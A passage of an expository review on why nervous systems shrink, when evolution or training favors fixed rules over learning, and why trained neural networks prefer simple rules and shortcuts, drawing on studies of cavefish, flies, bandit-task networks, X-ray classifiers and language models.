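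Watrobska, Codd and colleagues (2026), in *No detectable evidence for metabolic costs of long-term memory formation in honeybees*, tested whether bees use more energy when they form long-term memories. They taught 82 bees to associate an odor with sugar and gave another 79 the same sugar without the training. Over the next 20 hours, the trained bees drank significantly more sugar solution. In a second experiment, the researchers measured the carbon dioxide that groups of five bees produced from 1 to 72 hours after training, and found no difference from untrained groups. The measurement may have been too coarse to detect a small change in the brain's energy use. The extra drinking may also have had a cause other than memory, because the untrained bees in the first experiment had never entered the apparatus or smelled the odors.

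Flexible learning might also be a disadvantage for reasons other than energy. *The quick are the dead* reports that pheasants slower to reverse a learned association survived longer after release into the wild. The researchers did not measure the birds' energy use, so the faster learners may have died for other reasons, such as taking more risks.

### Three ways to lose an eye

A nervous system can shrink because selection favors using less energy, because mutations accumulate in genes that no longer matter, or as a side effect of selection for something else. Only the first explanation depends on how much energy neural tissue uses. The Mexican tetra, a small fish with sighted populations in rivers and blind ones in caves, is the best species for comparing the three. The two forms can interbreed, so researchers can trace the genes behind the difference.

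Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, estimated how much energy a fish could save by being blind. They removed eyes and brains and measured how much oxygen the tissue used. In a one-gram fish, the eyes and the part of the brain that handles vision accounted for 15 percent of resting metabolism. In an 8.5-gram fish, the share was 5 percent, because the eyes and brain grow more slowly than the rest of the body, so young fish gain most from being blind.

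*Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (2014), by the same team, reports that cavefish also save energy by lacking a daily metabolic rhythm. River fish use more oxygen during the day, while cavefish have lost this rhythm and use 27 percent less energy as a result.

These figures show that the savings are large enough to matter, but not that they caused the blindness. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, point out that a cavefish embryo still begins to build eyes, which then degenerate. The fish probably saves little energy on building eyes, so any benefit has to come from not maintaining them later. It is also uncertain whether the caves were short of food. Charles Breder, who studied the fish there in the 1940s, doubted that they were, although darkness makes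 even plentiful food hard to find.

*Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* describes another blind cavefish, a South American species that senses its surroundings with an electric field, which can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy. Since the cavefish still produce strong fields, the study infers that they lost their eyes by decay and not to save energy. That inference is weak, because a fish that depends on its electric sense in the dark could benefit from spending energy on it while still saving energy by losing useless eyes.

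Decay needs no savings at all. In a river, selection removes mutations that damage the eyes, because blind fish do badly. In a dark cave those mutations do no harm, and a few will spread by chance. In a small population, the probability that every fish carries a broken version of a particular gene after *t* generations is roughly

*P* = 1 − e^(−*ut*)

where *u* is the chance of a mutation breaking the gene in one generation. Culver and colleagues cite a rate of about 1 in 100,000, and an estimate that the cave and river fish separated 161,000 to 191,000 generations ago. With those numbers, *P* is 80 to 85 percent, so decay has had plenty of time. But another estimate puts the separation at only 20,000 years. If a generation in the wild takes five years, *P* is then below 5 percent.

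Decay also has to outpace the supply of working genes that river fish bring into the caves. In one model that Culver and colleagues describe, decay dominates only if immigrants are rarer than new mutations. Another analysis found that a gene for blindness would need an advantage of about 1 percent per generation to take over. This is evidence that selection helped remove the eyes, but the advantage could come from saved energy or from some other effect of the same genes.

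Several genes seem to have more than one effect. The gene *sonic hedgehog* is active across a wider area in cavefish embryos than in river fish embryos, and experimentally altering its activity changes the eyes, the jaws and the number of taste buds. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* examined cavefish's tendency to swim toward vibrations, which helps them catch prey in the dark. In crosses between cave and river fish, this behavior was associated with small eyes, and the genes for both lay in the same two regions of the genome. Selection for finding prey could therefore have reduced the eyes as a by-product. But the regions are large enough to hold many genes, so separate neighboring genes might control the two traits.

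The clearest case is albinism, which many cavefish have because of mutations in a gene called *oca2*. When researchers broke this gene in river fish, the fish became albino and slept less. The DNA around the gene shows signs that selection favored the broken version in several caves. Perhaps fish that sleep less have more time to feed, though nobody has shown that this helps them in a cave.

Raising sighted and blind fish together in the dark could separate the explanations more directly. If blindness evolved because it saves energy, the blind fish should do better when food is scarce, and their advantage should shrink as food becomes plentiful. If eye genes simply decayed, sight should make no difference, however much food there is. If blindness was a side effect of selection for another useful trait, switching off that trait without restoring the eyes should remove the blind fish's advantage.

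To distinguish selection from decay, geneticists have crossed cave and river fish and checked whether each cave version of a gene makes a trait larger or smaller. Almost all the cave versions that affect eye size make the eyes smaller, while some of those that affect the number of pigment cells increase it and others reduce it. Some researchers concluded that selection reduced the eyes and decay reduced the pigment. But a random mutation is much more likely to damage an eye than to enlarge it, so decay could produce the same one-sided pattern. Culver and colleagues think both processes probably contributed to both losses.

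### Why domestic animals have smaller brains

All three explanations could also apply to the reduced relative brain size of domestic animals, even though these animals usually have enough to eat.

Lesch and colleagues propose an energy trade-off between brain and gut in domestic cats. Domestic cats eat more starch than wildcats because they live on scraps as well as prey. A longer gut would help them digest the starch, and a smaller brain could free the energy to maintain that gut. Comparing gut length and brain size in wildcats and domestic cats would test this, but no one had done so when Lesch and colleagues made the proposal.

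Relaxed selection is another possibility. Under human care, smaller-brained animals that would have died in the wild could survive and breed. New mutations alone would produce the change slowly. At the rate Culver and colleagues cite for cavefish, a given gene would have only about a 10 percent chance of decaying in 10,000 generations. But wild populations already contain animals with somewhat smaller brains, so relaxed selection could begin to have an effect before new mutations arise.

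The third candidate explanation is that smaller brains are a side effect of breeding for tameness. People may have bred from the tamest animals, and tameness may depend partly on the neural crest, a group of cells in the embryo that helps form the face, the pigment cells and part of the adrenal glands. Fewer of these cells could explain why domestic animals often have white patches and floppy ears. The link to brain size is still hypothetical. The neural crest hypothesis also predicts that domestic cats have shorter snouts than wildcats, but Lesch and colleagues found no evidence of this.

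Researchers have to establish that the difference is inherited before choosing among these explanations, since captivity itself can affect a growing brain. Nengovhela, Ivy and colleagues (2023) show how to do this with deer mice in *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions*. Mice from 4,350 meters have smaller braincases for their skull length than mice from 430 meters. The difference was even larger among mice born in a laboratory at sea level to parents from each place, so it can't be a direct effect of mountain life.

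Breeding wild animals for tameness alone tests the side-effect explanation. Agnvall, Bélteky and Jensen (2017) did this with red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, and found that the tamer lines evolved smaller brains for their body size. But when Hecht and colleagues (2021) scanned foxes from a long Russian breeding experiment, they found more gray matter in the tame line than in ordinary farm foxes. The line bred for aggression also had more, so tameness itself may not have been the cause.

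Pohle and colleagues (2023) found that American mink descended from escaped farm animals in Poland had regained almost the full relative brain size of wild mink within about 50 generations. Mutations that disabled genes would rarely be reversed that quickly. Either the farmed mink still carried the genes for larger brains and selection favored them again, or growing up outside a cage was enough to enlarge the brain. Raising feral and farmed mink in the same conditions would distinguish these explanations.

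## When does a fixed rule beat learning?

Learning takes time as well as energy. An animal that has to find out which foods are safe makes mistakes, and its offspring have to learn the same things again. Hollis and Guillette (2015), in *What Associative Learning in Insects Tells Us*, list other drawbacks that theorists have proposed. Learners may breed later, need more care from their parents and face more danger when young, and their development can go wrong. An animal born with the right response avoids these drawbacks.

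The usual explanation for why animals learn anyway is that the world changes. But some kinds of change make learning useless.

### Change between generations and within a lifetime

In 1991, the biologist David Stephens distinguished predictability between generations from predictability within a lifetime. The first is high when a response that worked for the parents also works for their offspring, and the second is high when what an animal learns today is still true tomorrow. In his model, selection favors learning only when predictability is low between generations and high within a lifetime.

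Suppose an animal eats berries, some of them poisonous. If the same berry is safe in every generation, selection can build in a preference for it, and learning adds nothing. If the safe berry changes from day to day, what an animal learned yesterday doesn't help it today, so the effort of learning is wasted. Learning is worthwhile if the safe berry differs between generations but stays the same throughout an animal's life.

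Mery and Kawecki bred fruit flies for better learning under these conditions. They made one fruit flavor bitter, then later bred only from eggs laid on the other flavor. They switched the bitter flavor each generation, as Kawecki explains in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*. A fly with an inborn preference for pineapple would have chosen wrongly every other generation, while a fly that remembered the bitter taste would always have chosen correctly.

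Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, used a similar procedure but separately varied the reliability of experience and the reliability of a fixed preference. The first is how well the bitter taste predicted which flavor was the wrong place to lay eggs, and the second is how consistently the same flavor was the right one. Their model predicts that learning will evolve only when experience is more reliable than a fixed preference.

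A fixed rule can be best even when experience is informative. Suppose pineapple is the right choice in 90 percent of generations, while a bitter taste correctly identifies the wrong flavor 75 percent of the time. A fly that always chooses pineapple is right more often than one that follows its experience. Combining both sources of information doesn't improve on the fixed rule, because the odds that pineapple is right start at nine to one and fall only to three to one if it tastes bitter, so pineapple is still the better choice.

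*Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), the dissertation behind the experiment, reports that it ran for 30 generations. Whether learning evolved depended on the combination of the two reliabilities. Where a fixed preference was the better guide, the flies lost the ability to learn the task. This is some of the most direct evidence that selection can make behavior less flexible, because the experimenters controlled the conditions rather than inferring them from an animal's evolutionary past.

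Selection also affects what animals learn about. In a second experiment, Dunlap-Lehtilä varied the reliability of smells and colors separately. After 40 generations, flies from populations where smells were reliable learned better about smells than about colors, and the reverse was true where colors were reliable. Mery and Kawecki's flies evolved a broader ability. They were selected only for remembering which fruit flavor was bitter, but they also became better at avoiding an odor that accompanied violent shaking. Perhaps selection produces narrower learning when some cues are misleading, since a fly that learned as readily from those cues as from reliable ones would often be wrong.

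Hollis and Guillette question the assumption behind these models that animals don't learn unless selection gives them the ability. By their count, researchers have demonstrated associative learning (learning that one thing goes with another) in nearly half of the 30 orders of insects. In an earlier paper, *Associative Learning in Insects* (2011), they review their own evidence of learning in antlion larvae, which sit and wait for prey and seemed unlikely to need it. They argue that any nervous system may be able to form simple associations. If so, the models describe when selection overrides an existing ability.

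The fly experiments are compatible with this view. Kawecki reports that ordinary flies showed no detectable learning in the standard test but could score about as well as the selected flies after enough training. Selection had made those flies learn faster and remember longer. Selection may therefore favor a fixed rule over learning while leaving an animal able to learn slowly.

The relevant kind of change is harder to measure outside the laboratory. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, found that models differ markedly in what they mean by "change", and that few experiments had tested them directly. Whether a species should learn depends on how quickly its habitat changes compared with the animal's lifespan, and on whether the animal can detect the change in time, so knowing that the habitat is changeable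 isn't enough to tell.

### How learning can turn into instinct

Learning can also help a fixed behavior evolve. James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that a behavior animals first had to learn could later become inborn, even though learning didn't alter their genes. *Evolution, Learning, and Instinct* describes this Baldwin effect in two steps. First, animals that can learn a useful behavior do better, so their genes spread. Then, because learning takes energy and time and can involve dangerous mistakes, selection may favor a rigid mechanism that produces the same behavior without learning.

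In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated an extreme case. Each organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2^20 (about a million) combinations of present and absent connections gave any advantage. An organism with 19 correct connections did no better than one with none, so selection couldn't favor any organism until one got all 20 right by chance. Even then, its offspring would probably lose the combination unless it mated with a near-identical partner.

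Hinton and Nowlan then let each gene specify that a connection was present, specify that it was absent, or leave a switch for the organism to set. Organisms tried random switch settings throughout their lives and kept any combination that completed the good network. An organism with ten correct genes and ten switches has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each trial, and a 62 percent chance of succeeding within a thousand trials. With 15 correct genes and five switches, the chance on each trial is 1 in 32. Every additional correct gene now helps. As Houghton (2024) puts it in *Cooperation as well as learning*, learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

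The learning population found the good network after producing far fewer than a million organisms. Without learning, the simulation never found it. But many organisms kept a few switches, because selection to replace the last ones was very weak. With three switches left, an organism needs only eight trials on average, so it gains little from being born with another connection already set. Whether the second step of the Baldwin effect finishes therefore depends on how much the remaining learning reduces an organism's chances of surviving and reproducing. Eight attempts at opening a nut would reduce them far less than eight attempts at avoiding a snake.

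Hinton and Nowlan designed the problem to be nearly impossible for evolution alone. They acknowledged that the effect is of little interest if each small genetic improvement already helps, because evolution can then progress step by step without learning. The organisms also had to recognize the good network when they found it, so some ability to tell success from failure must evolve first.

In real animals, learning can speed up or slow down genetic change, according to Kawecki. Experimenters selected flies for laying eggs on pineapple in every generation. Flies that could learn from quinine which flavor to avoid evolved a stronger inborn preference for pineapple than flies that could not. When the experimenters selected for orange instead, the flies that could learn evolved a weaker inborn preference for orange than the others. Learning may have slowed the change because a fly that learns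 to choose orange gains little from an inborn preference for it.

In both cases, the flies given the opportunity to learn also became better learners, even though the same flavor was right in every generation. Learning may have been a useful temporary substitute because the flies had not yet evolved a strong enough fixed preference. This could explain the apparent conflict with Stephens's model.

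### Learning not to learn

In the Baldwin effect, evolution, a slow process across generations, shapes the faster process of learning within each lifetime. Wang (2020) compares this in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* with meta-learning, or "learning to learn", in which researchers train a neural network on many related tasks until it can adapt to a new one by itself. Lange and Sprekeler (2020) ask in *Learning Not to Learn* when such training instead produces a network that doesn't adapt at all.

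The task is a two-armed bandit, which resembles a choice between two slot machines. The safe arm always pays 0. The risky arm's average payout, *μ*, stays the same throughout one lifetime of *T* pulls but differs between lifetimes, following a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation *σ*ₚ. Individual payouts vary around *μ* with standard deviation *σ*ₗ. The risky arm is usually worse than the safe one, but the agent can find out whether it is worse in its own lifetime only by pulling it.

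Lange and Sprekeler call *σ*ₚ the ecological uncertainty, because it determines how much the best choice varies between lifetimes. They use *σ*ₗ as a measure of task complexity, since noisier payouts take longer to learn from. The agent in their calculation pulls the risky arm *n* times, estimates its average payout and then uses whichever arm seems better for the rest of its life. The best number of exploratory pulls is

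*n*\* = arg max over *n* of { −*n* + E[(*T* − *n*) × *μ* × *p*(*μ̂* > 0)] }

The term −*n* is the expected loss from exploring, because each pull of the risky arm loses 1 on average. The rest is the expected benefit, which is the number of remaining pulls times the risky arm's average payout times the probability that the agent's estimate, *μ̂*, is above zero, in which case the agent keeps using that arm. E[ ] is the average over all the lifetimes the agent might face.

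The estimate combines the agent's results with what is normal for the risky arm:

*μ̂* = (−1/*σ*ₚ² + *n* *r̄*/*σ*ₗ²) / (1/*σ*ₚ² + *n*/*σ*ₗ²)

Here *r̄* is the average payout from the exploratory pulls. When payouts are noisy, the estimate stays close to −1 until the agent has made many pulls.

Without noise, a single pull reveals *μ* exactly. The agent loses 1 on average by making it. For each of the remaining *T* − 1 pulls, it then receives *μ* if *μ* is positive and 0 otherwise, which averages

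*σ*ₚ × φ(1/*σ*ₚ) − Φ(−1/*σ*ₚ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. With a spread (*σ*ₚ) of 0.5, this is only 0.0042 per pull. Over a lifetime of 100 pulls, the expected gain is about 0.42, less than the expected cost of 1, so the agent should never try the risky arm. The risky arm is better in only about 2 percent of lifetimes, and usually not by much. Exploring breaks even at about 237 pulls. With a spread of 2, the risky arm is better in 31 percent of lifetimes and sometimes pays much more. The expected gain over 100 pulls is then about 39, so exploring is clearly worthwhile.

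Noisy payouts are another reason not to learn. If the spread stays at 2 but individual payouts vary with a standard deviation of 20, the risky arm is still better in 31 percent of lifetimes, and an agent that knew *μ* from the start would still gain about 40 on average over 100 pulls. But ten exploratory pulls lose 10 on average and bring an expected gain of only 1.1, because the evidence is rarely strong enough to change the agent's choice. Exploring for longer gives a better estimate but leaves fewer pulls in which to use it, and in a lifetime of 100 pulls no amount of exploration makes up for the expected loss. In a lifetime of 1,000 pulls, about 85 exploratory pulls would bring an expected gain of 166, nearly twice the expected loss.

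A fixed rule can therefore be best when the agent can't finish learning in time to use the result, even if the rule is often wrong and adapting would bring large benefits. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that hard-coded behaviors should include some that are too complex to learn in a reasonable time, as well as those that always work. The break-even rule also has to account for timing, because the losses from learning come before the gains.

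A small increase in lifetime can change the best strategy abruptly. In the noisy example, exploration breaks even at a lifetime of about 430 pulls. The best number of exploratory pulls jumps from zero just below that length to about 35 just above it. Making only ten is worse than making none or 35, because those ten pulls reduce the reward by 10 and rarely change the decision.

The formula assumes the agent fixes the number of exploratory pulls in advance. An agent that could stop early after bad results would waste fewer pulls, so learning would be worthwhile in somewhat more cases.

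### Training networks on the same problem

The calculation describes an ideal agent that knows its lifespan, the spread and the noise. Lange and Sprekeler trained small recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, to see whether training would find the same strategies. After each pull, the network received its last choice, the payout and a signal for the time elapsed. Over 30,000 lifetimes, gradient descent adjusted the network's weights between one lifetime and the next. The weights stayed fixed within a lifetime, so the network could learn about the risky arm only through changes in its internal activity.

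The researchers then tested the networks on bandits whose risky arm always had an average payout of −1 and counted how often each network pulled it. In line with the theory, some networks explored and others always chose the safe arm, and longer lifetimes made exploration worthwhile over a wider range of conditions.

The two kinds of network also differed internally. In one network that learned, activity settled into one of two patterns, depending on which arm was better. In one that didn't, activity seemed to settle into a single pattern, and the network chose the safe arm even when the risky one was better. Lange and Sprekeler describe the learning networks as performing amortized inference, because training had already set how they would respond to each new payout. Both kinds therefore relied on something fixed during training, either a rule for learning or the choice of arm itself.

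Near the boundary between the two strategies, chance determined which one a network adopted. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different starting weights, under conditions in which learning was slightly better in theory. Some networks never pulled the risky arm, while the rest explored, some much more than others. Away from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted similar strategies.

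The abrupt change in the best strategy explains the split. If exploring a little is worse than both exploring a lot and not exploring, a network trained through small improvements can get stuck not exploring. Its failure to learn then doesn't show that a fixed rule scored best. A single trained network is also weak evidence of what a task favors, because another training run might produce the opposite strategy.

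Simulated evolution can get stuck in the same way. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* models animals that divide their time between learning and foraging. When a simulation starts with random networks, learning brings no benefit at first, so the time spent on it may evolve toward zero. By the time the networks could use learning, the animals may be doing too little of it for selection to improve. The researchers avoided this by giving every animal 20 learning episodes for the first 10,000 generations and only then letting the number evolve. Learning then persisted under a broad range of conditions and greatly improved performance. A lineage or network can therefore lack learning because the early stages brought no benefit, even where the finished ability would be useful.

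Lange and Sprekeler also tested a richer task, in which an agent moved around a six-by-six grid to collect rewards. A small reward was always in the same place. A medium one could be in any of five places and a large one in any of 11, and neither moved during the agent's lifetime. The agent couldn't see the rewards, and it returned to the start each time it found one.

Agents trained for short lifetimes repeatedly walked straight to the small reward. Those trained for longer lifetimes first explored for the medium reward, and those trained for the longest explored for the large one. Once an agent had found the large reward, it took a shorter route on later trips. When too little time remained for another trip, it went to the small reward instead.

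Agents with these strategies performed worse the more their lifetime in testing differed from the one in training, whether longer or shorter. An agent trained for a short life kept collecting the small reward even when it had plenty of time to look for a better one. Lange and Sprekeler point out that this could affect robots, because engineers who want a robot to adapt before it damages itself may train it with a short period for adaptation. A short period favors simple rules that explore too little to discover the best behavior.

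## Why do trained networks prefer simple rules and shortcuts?

A network can learn a narrow rule even when a general one would score just as well. Suppose a network is trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, and every waterbird in the training set is on water while every landbird is on land. A rule based on the background and a rule based on the bird would both score perfectly on the training set. Which one the network learns depends on the inductive bias of the training process, which is its tendency to produce some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Experiments usually find a simplicity bias, an inductive bias toward functions that are simple in some stated sense.

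### What "simple" can mean

Researchers use the word in at least five senses:

- Description length is the length of the shortest program that specifies a behavior, regardless of how long it takes to run. Nobody can calculate it exactly in general, so researchers use stand-ins, such as how far a compression algorithm can shorten a list of the outputs.
- Running time is the number of steps the computation takes.
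- A network with small weights is simple in another sense, and trainers often encourage small weights with a penalty called weight decay.
- A smooth or low-frequency function changes gradually as its input changes, like a long, slow wave.
- A function can also count as simple if it fills a large share of parameter space, meaning that many different settings of the weights produce it.

These senses can conflict. Suppose the shortest route through a maze of 1,000 by 1,000 cells has 10,000 moves. Each move goes in one of four directions, which takes two bits to record, so the stored route takes 20,000 bits. The general path-finder that numbers cells outward from the entrance might fit in a 500-character program, or 4,000 bits, not counting the maze layout, which it reads as input. The path-finder is therefore simpler by description length. But it may have to number a million cells before making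 its first move, while the stored route takes one lookup per move, so the stored route is simpler by running time. In a ten-by-ten maze with a 30-move route, the stored route takes only 60 bits and is simpler in both senses.

If a network does the same amount of work on every input, training doesn't reward speed unless the trainers add a penalty for slowness. But if such a network has a fixed number of layers, it can't carry out a procedure that needs more sequential steps than those layers allow, even if the procedure can be described briefly.

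A function can also have a short description without being smooth, and a short description doesn't guarantee that training will find the function. A parity function, which outputs whether an odd number of certain inputs are switched on, takes about one line of code, but flipping any of those inputs reverses the answer. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Shoshani and Shamir that networks with one hidden layer can fail to learn a fixed parity, and that the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of inputs involved. Other work found that training can succeed when some input patterns are more common than others.

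### Simple functions are common among random networks

Some of the bias exists before training begins. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions, and the network could represent almost all of them. The researchers set its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

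If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Instead, some appeared again and again. The probability of the *r*-th most common function was close to

*P*(*r*) = 1 / (*r* × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89*r*)

By this formula, the most common function appears in about 1 percent of random networks, while the rarest is some 39 orders of magnitude less likely. The common functions all had outputs that a compression algorithm could shorten a great deal. Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this from a theorem that limits how often a complex output can appear:

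*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

Here *K*(*f*) is the estimated complexity of the function *f*, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the network's design. Other measures of complexity gave similar results, although the measures sometimes differed on how regular a particular function was.

To extend the result from random networks to trained ones, the researchers assumed that gradient descent picks roughly at random among the weight settings that fit the training data. If so, it will usually find a simple function, because most of those settings produce simple functions. This should help when the true pattern is simple and hurt when it isn't. When the researchers trained their small network, it did make more errors on new inputs as the target function became more complex.

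Some researchers instead explain the success of neural networks by proposing that solutions that work on new data occupy more of parameter space. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) argues that this follows from simplicity bias and is not a rival explanation. Whether a solution works on new data depends on what those data are like, so the training set alone can't determine it. Simple functions occupy the large volume, and they work on new data when the target is simple.

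The bias also depends on the network's design. *Sometimes less is more* mentions a 2025 design that favors complex functions instead because it uses specialized activation functions (the formulas that determine each artificial neuron's output).

### Slow waves before fast ones

Training adds its own bias because networks learn some parts of a function sooner than others. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a curve made of waves of different frequencies. The networks fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest-frequency one. Slightly disturbing the weights also destroyed the high-frequency waves more easily, which suggests that a network can represent them only if many weights are finely tuned together.

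*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) analyzed shallow, very wide networks and found that the time needed to learn a wave grows with the square of its frequency. A wave with ten times the frequency takes about a hundred times as long to learn. If a low-frequency wave fits the data, training may finish before the network learns a high-frequency one.

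Later work has confirmed in many settings that networks tend to learn low-frequency patterns, which vary slowly, before high-frequency ones. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) describes this as a serious handicap for networks that solve physics equations, whose solutions often combine slow and fast variation. *Spectral methods* (2026) reports that theorists can explain it for some kinds of network. They break the target into patterns and calculate how quickly training learns each one, and they find that it learns the low-frequency patterns fastest.

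Smoother functions are not always better, though. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found the same bias in image classifiers, but changes to training that raised accuracy on new images tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies near the examples of each class. A good classifier's output may need to vary little among pictures of cats but change sharply between cats and dogs.

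### Networks that use only the simplest feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found that networks' preference for simple functions is much stronger than a tendency to use simple features first and then add more complex ones. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates two classes.

Each of Shah and colleagues' artificial examples consisted of 50 numbers, or features. For one feature, a single cut separated the classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts. Any one of the 50 was enough for a perfect score. To test which features the trained networks used, the researchers shuffled the features' values among the examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all 49 complex features made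 no difference. The result was the same with 249 complex features. The networks were able to learn the complex features, because they scored 100 percent when the researchers removed the simple one.

The networks' rule failed if a single number changed, while a rule that combined all the features would have failed only if many numbers changed at once.

The same effect appeared in pictures that had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Several standard image networks used only the digit, even though one of these designs could distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

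The bias persisted even when it lowered accuracy. In another dataset, the simple feature was right only 95 percent of the time, while each complex feature was always right. The networks still used the simple one and scored about 95 percent on new examples. An extensive search over training settings didn't fix this, though other settings might have. These datasets separated simple features from complex ones more clearly than real data usually do.

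Transformers, the more recent design behind today's language models, also have a simplicity bias. *Sometimes less is more* describes 2026 work in which this bias was so strong that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which transformers failed to learn.

### Shortcuts in X-rays and language

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many of deep learning's failures come from what they called shortcut learning. A network learns a shortcut when, instead of the intended rule, it learns one that works on the training data but fails when conditions change. Shortcuts usually also work on test data of the same kind, so an ordinary test won't reveal them. They suggested that shortcut learning may be common to animals and machines, since psychologists and teachers are familiar with similar problems.

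One medical example is detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on X-rays. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain into the chest, and the drain shows up on later X-rays. A network can therefore score well by detecting drains, but the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a drain yet.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal et al., 2026) cites an earlier network that scored 0.940 on images with chest drains and 0.770 on images without. The score is the probability that the network ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a score of 0.770 means the network ranked nearly one pair in four wrongly.

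Pedersen and colleagues tested a newer model, MedCLIP, which learned from medical images and reports. They froze its image network and trained simple classifiers on its internal activity. The classifier with the most information, at the end of the network, scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap. Bad labels could be part of the reason. An automatic system had marked which of the healthy patients' images contained drains, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images that the researchers checked by eye.

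Editing the images gives stronger evidence than sorting them, because only the edited feature is supposed to change. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one disease to X-rays of patients with no findings. All four models they tested changed their predictions for other diseases too. Some of these changes may have been correct, because the generator often enlarged the heart when it was only supposed to add a different disease. Training a network on both edited and real images improved its accuracy and removed most of the unwanted changes. But the network then tended to underestimate a disease when another was present, apparently because it had learned a new shortcut from the edited images, which each had only one added disease.

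Language models use shortcuts as well. In one common test, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the second sentences for MNLI, a widely used collection of such pairs, often produced contradictions by adding words such as "not" or "never". A model can therefore guess many answers from these words without understanding how the sentences are related.

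In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on sentence pairs based on Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, so the models couldn't have memorized them. Some pairs imitated MNLI's style, while others avoided its best-known cues. The researchers then deleted every noun. For example, "The committee did not approve the budget" would become "The did not approve the", which has little meaning but still contains "not".

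Without nouns, the models kept 50 to 75 percent of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style pairs, which had cues, and 37 to 57 percent on the pairs without cues. Every model did better on the pairs with cues. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, removing words such as "not", the order reversed in all seven models. They kept 42 to 59 percent on the MNLI-style pairs and 62 to 74 percent on the others. The exact figures are uncertain because the two kinds of pair also differed in length, and each pair usually had a label from only one of the 14 volunteers who checked them. But the reversal is hard to explain unless the models were using the cues.

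The same models correctly answered 93 to 98 percent of the intact pairs that had no cues, so they could draw the inference when no shortcut was available. Evidence that a model uses a shortcut therefore doesn't show that it lacks the more general ability.

The sentence pairs can't show how a model acquires such a habit, but Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) created one on purpose in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They further trained OLMo 2 language models on facts from several subject areas, always using the same sentence pattern for a given kind of fact. The patterns all meant that two things were related and differed only in grammar. Afterwards, the largest model scored 0.94 when a question used its usual pattern and 0.40 when it used a pattern from another subject. Replacing key words in the usual pattern with their opposites only lowered the score to 0.93. The two smaller models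 had similar gaps, so size didn't solve the problem.

### How a shortcut removes the pressure to learn more

Gradient descent learns from errors. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, write each change to the weights as a sum over the training examples:

change in weights = −*λ* × Σ (∂*ℓ*/∂*f*) × (∂*f*/∂*θ*)

Here *λ* is the step size, *ℓ* is the error on an example, *f* is the network's output and *θ* is the weights. In each term of the sum, the first factor is how strongly an example moves the weights, and the second is the direction. With the usual error measure for classification, the strength is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, so an example that the network already answers correctly and confidently hardly changes the weights.

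Suppose the background matches the bird in 950 of 1,000 bird photographs. An untrained network gives each answer a probability of 50 percent, so each photograph pushes the network with a strength of 0.5. All 1,000 push it toward recognizing the bird, for a total of 500. Of those, 950 also push it toward using the background and 50 push against that, for a net total of 450.

Although the bird has slightly more support, a network can still rely on the background if the background's signal in the pixels is stronger. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, networks had to classify handwritten digits as low or high. Ninety percent of the low digits were red, and ninety percent of the high digits were green. The networks first learned color, which accounted for 25 percent of the variation in the images, compared with 17 percent for digit group.

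Once the network has learned the background rule, it is 95 percent confident in what the background indicates. The 950 typical photographs then push with a strength of only 0.05 each, while the 50 exceptions push with 0.95 each. These cancel out for the background, so that rule stops growing. Both groups still push toward the bird, but their total strength has fallen by four-fifths:

| Stage of training | Push toward the bird from 950 typical photographs | Push toward the bird from 50 exceptions | Total |
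|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| After learning the background | 47.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| After also memorizing the exceptions | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

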